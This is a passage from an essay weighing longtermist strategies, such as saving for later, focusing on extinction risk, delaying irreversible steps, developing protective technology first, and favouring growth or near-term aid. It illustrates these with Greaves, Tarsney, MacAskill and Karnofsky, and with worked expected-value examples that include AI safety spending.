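Greaves and Tarsney accept that future needs may be less urgent, that someone may take the saved money, and that later managers may misuse it. They answer that these risks lower the ideal amount of saving, but not to zero, and that donors now save very little for the distant future. This is a reasonable case for a few long-lived funds. Franklin's bequests lasted 200 years, but the Ford Foundation drifted from its founders' aims within decades, so bad management is probably a greater risk than theft.

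Some major donors have chosen to spend faster. Cari Tuna, who with her husband provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that uncertainty "doesn’t have to mean inaction". She regretted earlier hesitation over lead poisoning, which does irreversible harm to children. AI adds another reason to hurry, because if the important decisions come within a few years, a fund that pays out in 2100 will be too late to influence them. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

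People can also prepare while they wait. In *Call to vigilance*, Karnofsky (2021) advised readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could find and otherwise get into a better position to act later. Muehlhauser, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, similarly recommended spending years working in government or AI companies to build skill and credibility. He guessed that a "crunch time" for the most important decisions about AI, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

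The British campaign against the slave trade shows how preparing early can succeed. An organised movement was ready when friendly governments took office, though it had done nothing to put them there. Coefficient Giving reports a shortage of people in 2026, which also suggests that those who trained in 2021 made a good bet. But a movement may lose its members or its purpose while it waits. If 5 per cent leave each year, about 36 per cent of the original members will remain after 20 years, and the new ones may want something else. People who spend a decade rising through an AI company also acquire friends, habits and shares that may change their minds about what the company should do.

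Saving and preparing increase m, but someone else still has to find a q above 0.5. If nobody does, the group will have gained power without knowing how to use it.

### Working only on extinction risks

A longtermist can also concede most of the objection and keep only the projects it affects least. Greaves and Tarsney call a modest view of this kind minimal longtermism, which holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. It may require no other kind of project, not affect most everyday decisions, and call for less than, say, 2 per cent of world output. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many ways to improve the far future and that far-future effects dominate nearly every decision.

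Greaves and Tarsney think the arguments for the expansive view are much more speculative than those for reducing extinction risk. Most attempts to influence the far future look intractable to them, and they make an exception for preventing extinction mainly because extinction is permanent. Enormous numbers of talented people have been trying to improve values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Greaves and Tarsney worry that a broad commitment to "longtermism" leads people to overrate hopeless projects by grouping them with valuable work on existential risk.

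Two per cent of world output is more than $2 trillion a year, about 2,000 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, so even the minimal view would leave longtermists with plenty to do.

On cautious assumptions, however, its best projects are not overwhelmingly good. Greaves and MacAskill use published estimates to put the chance of extinction from a pandemic this century at about 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by a relative 1%. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, each $100 would save about 0.02 future lives, slightly fewer than the 0.025 lives that $100 spent on bednets saves now. If there will be 10¹⁸, each $100 would save about 200.

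Focusing on extinction settles which outcome is better, but a planner must also know which action makes that outcome more likely. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that survival is better than extinction but only 60 per cent sure that a project makes survival more likely. The chance that the project makes the better outcome more likely is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4, or 59.8 per cent, so near-certainty about which outcome is better does little to offset doubt about the project's effect.

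This problem barely arises with asteroids, because they don't respond to what people do. It is greater with governments and terrorists, who do respond, and with advanced AI, because nobody knows how it will behave. The "caution" and "competition" camps both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they favour opposite actions. A technique meant to make the first very capable AI safe could conceivably make it dangerous when it would otherwise have been harmless. That seems unlikely, but it illustrates why estimating what a dollar of AI safety work achieves requires technical assumptions that an estimate for asteroids doesn't need.

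Effective altruists also disagree about whether to give up on improving the futures in which humanity survives. Those in favor of giving up argue that humanity could survive in so many different ways that a change may help in one future and do harm in another, and nobody knows which is more likely. Extinction, they say, at least has identifiable causes that people can try to avoid. Defenders of broader work cite successes such as votes for women, civil rights laws and free HIV treatment, but disagree about whether protest or the agreement of elites did more to achieve them.

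Most of these successes, like abolition, relieved people who were suffering at the time. They are therefore better evidence for working on present injustices than for trying to choose the values people will hold in the year 3000.

### Keeping options open

If nobody can tell which future is best, it may be better not to settle the question now. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky ranks several ways the arrival of advanced AI might go, and in his favourite, countries coordinate well enough to delay every irreversible step. People could then spend a long period deciding together what they want. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the Long Reflection.

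Waiting is valuable when people will learn something before they have to choose. Suppose an irreversible step is equally likely to be worth 100 units or −100. Taking it now has an expected value of zero. If people wait for a test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and take the step only when the result is favourable, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 30 units. Nobody has to know in advance whether the step is good, so this policy partly avoids the problem of not knowing which way to steer.

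The gain from waiting is lost if someone else acts first. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of taking the step without testing, the chance that the choice is still open after ten years is only 35 per cent, and the value of waiting that long falls to about 10 units. So the policy needs coordination, which small groups can rarely provide. An authority that could stop every country and company from taking an irreversible step could also take one itself.

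Delay has its own drawbacks. If the step would have cured diseases, people die while others deliberate. People also have to recognise which steps are irreversible before they take them. And later generations may not use the extra time to reflect.

### Developing protections first

Differential technological development, Drago's answer to Mechanize, is a fairly rare idea outside longtermism. Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021) observes that people are more often for or against technology as a whole.

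Suppose a dangerous technology will appear in 10 years and a protection against it in 12, and each unprotected year carries a 5 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe. The risk over the two-year gap is about 10 per cent. Developing the protection two years sooner would remove that risk, even though everyone would have had the protection by year 12 anyway. Preventing a permanent catastrophe would have a lasting effect, whereas an earlier start to cotton spinning would have made little difference once other countries caught up.

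The main difficulty is telling which technologies protect people. In 1815 Humphry Davy designed a lamp that was less likely to ignite the gas in coal mines. Mine owners used it to open seams that had been too dangerous to work, and accidents increased in the following years. A planner trying to make early industry safer would very likely have funded that lamp.

Training AI systems with human feedback, so that they reflect preferences that are hard to define, is a similar example. In 2021 Karnofsky listed it in Cold Takes as clearly valuable research. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 greatly intensified commercial competition. The method did make models better at following people's wishes, but whether it reduced the overall danger depends on how much the extra competition matters, which is again the dispute between caution and competition. Methods for detecting deception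 or inspecting a model's aims seem less likely to intensify competition, though a company that trusts its inspections may release its models sooner.

### Rowing and steering

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares the world to a ship. "Rowing" means advancing science, technology and economic growth, which moves the ship faster towards wherever it is going. "Steering" means anticipating where it is going and trying to change course. Someone who doubts that anyone can steer might reasonably choose to work on rowing instead.

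Rowing has a better record than steering. Karnofsky thinks it has improved life for the vast majority of people over the past two centuries, though he says nobody fully understands why. He is much less sure that it did so in the hundreds of thousands of years before that. Steering has had some embarrassing failures, the worst of which was communism. Karnofsky reports that longtermists have looked for examples of people who successfully anticipated and influenced a particular development more than 10 to 20 years away, and haven't found much.

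Rowers don't need much individual influence, because small contributions to knowledge and wealth add up. But they have to assume that the ship is heading somewhere good. As with growth in 1750, faster progress brings dangers forward along with benefits. Some argue that faster growth reduces existential risk by shortening the dangerous period before people learn to manage their weapons. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument inconclusive, since growth might also bring AI forward to a time when governments and companies have worse values.

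Greaves and Tarsney doubt that faster growth does much for the far future. If living standards and population on Earth eventually level off, more growth now gets people to the plateau sooner but doesn't raise it. If the plateau lasts a million years, reaching it a year earlier adds about a millionth of its total value. Raising the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point would add as much. Greaves and Tarsney think the argument for growth is stronger if people settle space, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach each year. But a society that survives the next century could start settling space then and lose very little.

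Karnofsky favours steering despite its poor record. He argues that the events most likely to shape the future, such as climate change and advanced AI, are easier to foresee than such events used to be. This doesn't answer Garfinkel, whose planner of 1750 foresees the rise of industry and still doesn't know what to do. People can foresee both climate change and advanced AI, but they know a remedy for climate change, which is to emit less, and only part of one for AI.

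Karnofsky is also cautious about rowing if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Two centuries of fairly steady growth may not be much of a guide to growth many times faster.

### Turning to near-term work

The remaining policy is to stop trying to influence the distant future and help people who are alive or will be soon. Karnofsky thinks work on fairness, such as civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid, has a very good record. The results of this work also appear soon enough for people to correct their mistakes.

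Critics of longtermism have asked whether it recommends anything else. One critic sets four conditions for a successful longtermist intervention: good evidence supports it, longtermists thought of it after the term was coined in 2017, people can do it now or soon, and we wouldn't want it anyway for near-term reasons. Every proposal fails by this standard. Work to prevent extinction is older than the word "longtermism". Many people already pursue growth and moral progress for their own benefit. Space settlement can wait, and patient philanthropy leaves open what the money is for.

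Requiring the idea to be new is a fair test of whether longtermism has lived up to its publicity, but a donor has no reason to care who thought of an action first. A better reply is that longtermism can change how much people spend on old priorities. Someone who counts future generations might support far more asteroid detection than someone who counts only the living. Critics can answer that the extra money often goes to long shots that look worthwhile only because of the immense number of future people.

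For AI, the two views may recommend much the same spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe this century from 0.1 to 0.099 per cent. If a catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people now alive, that money would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets are more cost-effective, at about $4,000 a life. But Greaves and MacAskill also report that experts tend to put the risk between 1 and 10 per cent. If the same money cut the risk from 1 to 0.99 per cent, each life would cost $1,250 to save, and the AI work would be more cost-effective than bednets even without counting future people. A donor with near-term aims would still have to judge whether the work would lower the risk or raise it.

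The four doubts largely don't apply to near-term work if the donor funds it to help people now. Its effects on the distant future are as unknown as those of anything else. But a donor who counts only present people has no reason to prevent a disaster that would harm only later generations. If a government used AI to lock in its values for a million years while treating its present citizens well, such a donor would have no grounds for stopping it.
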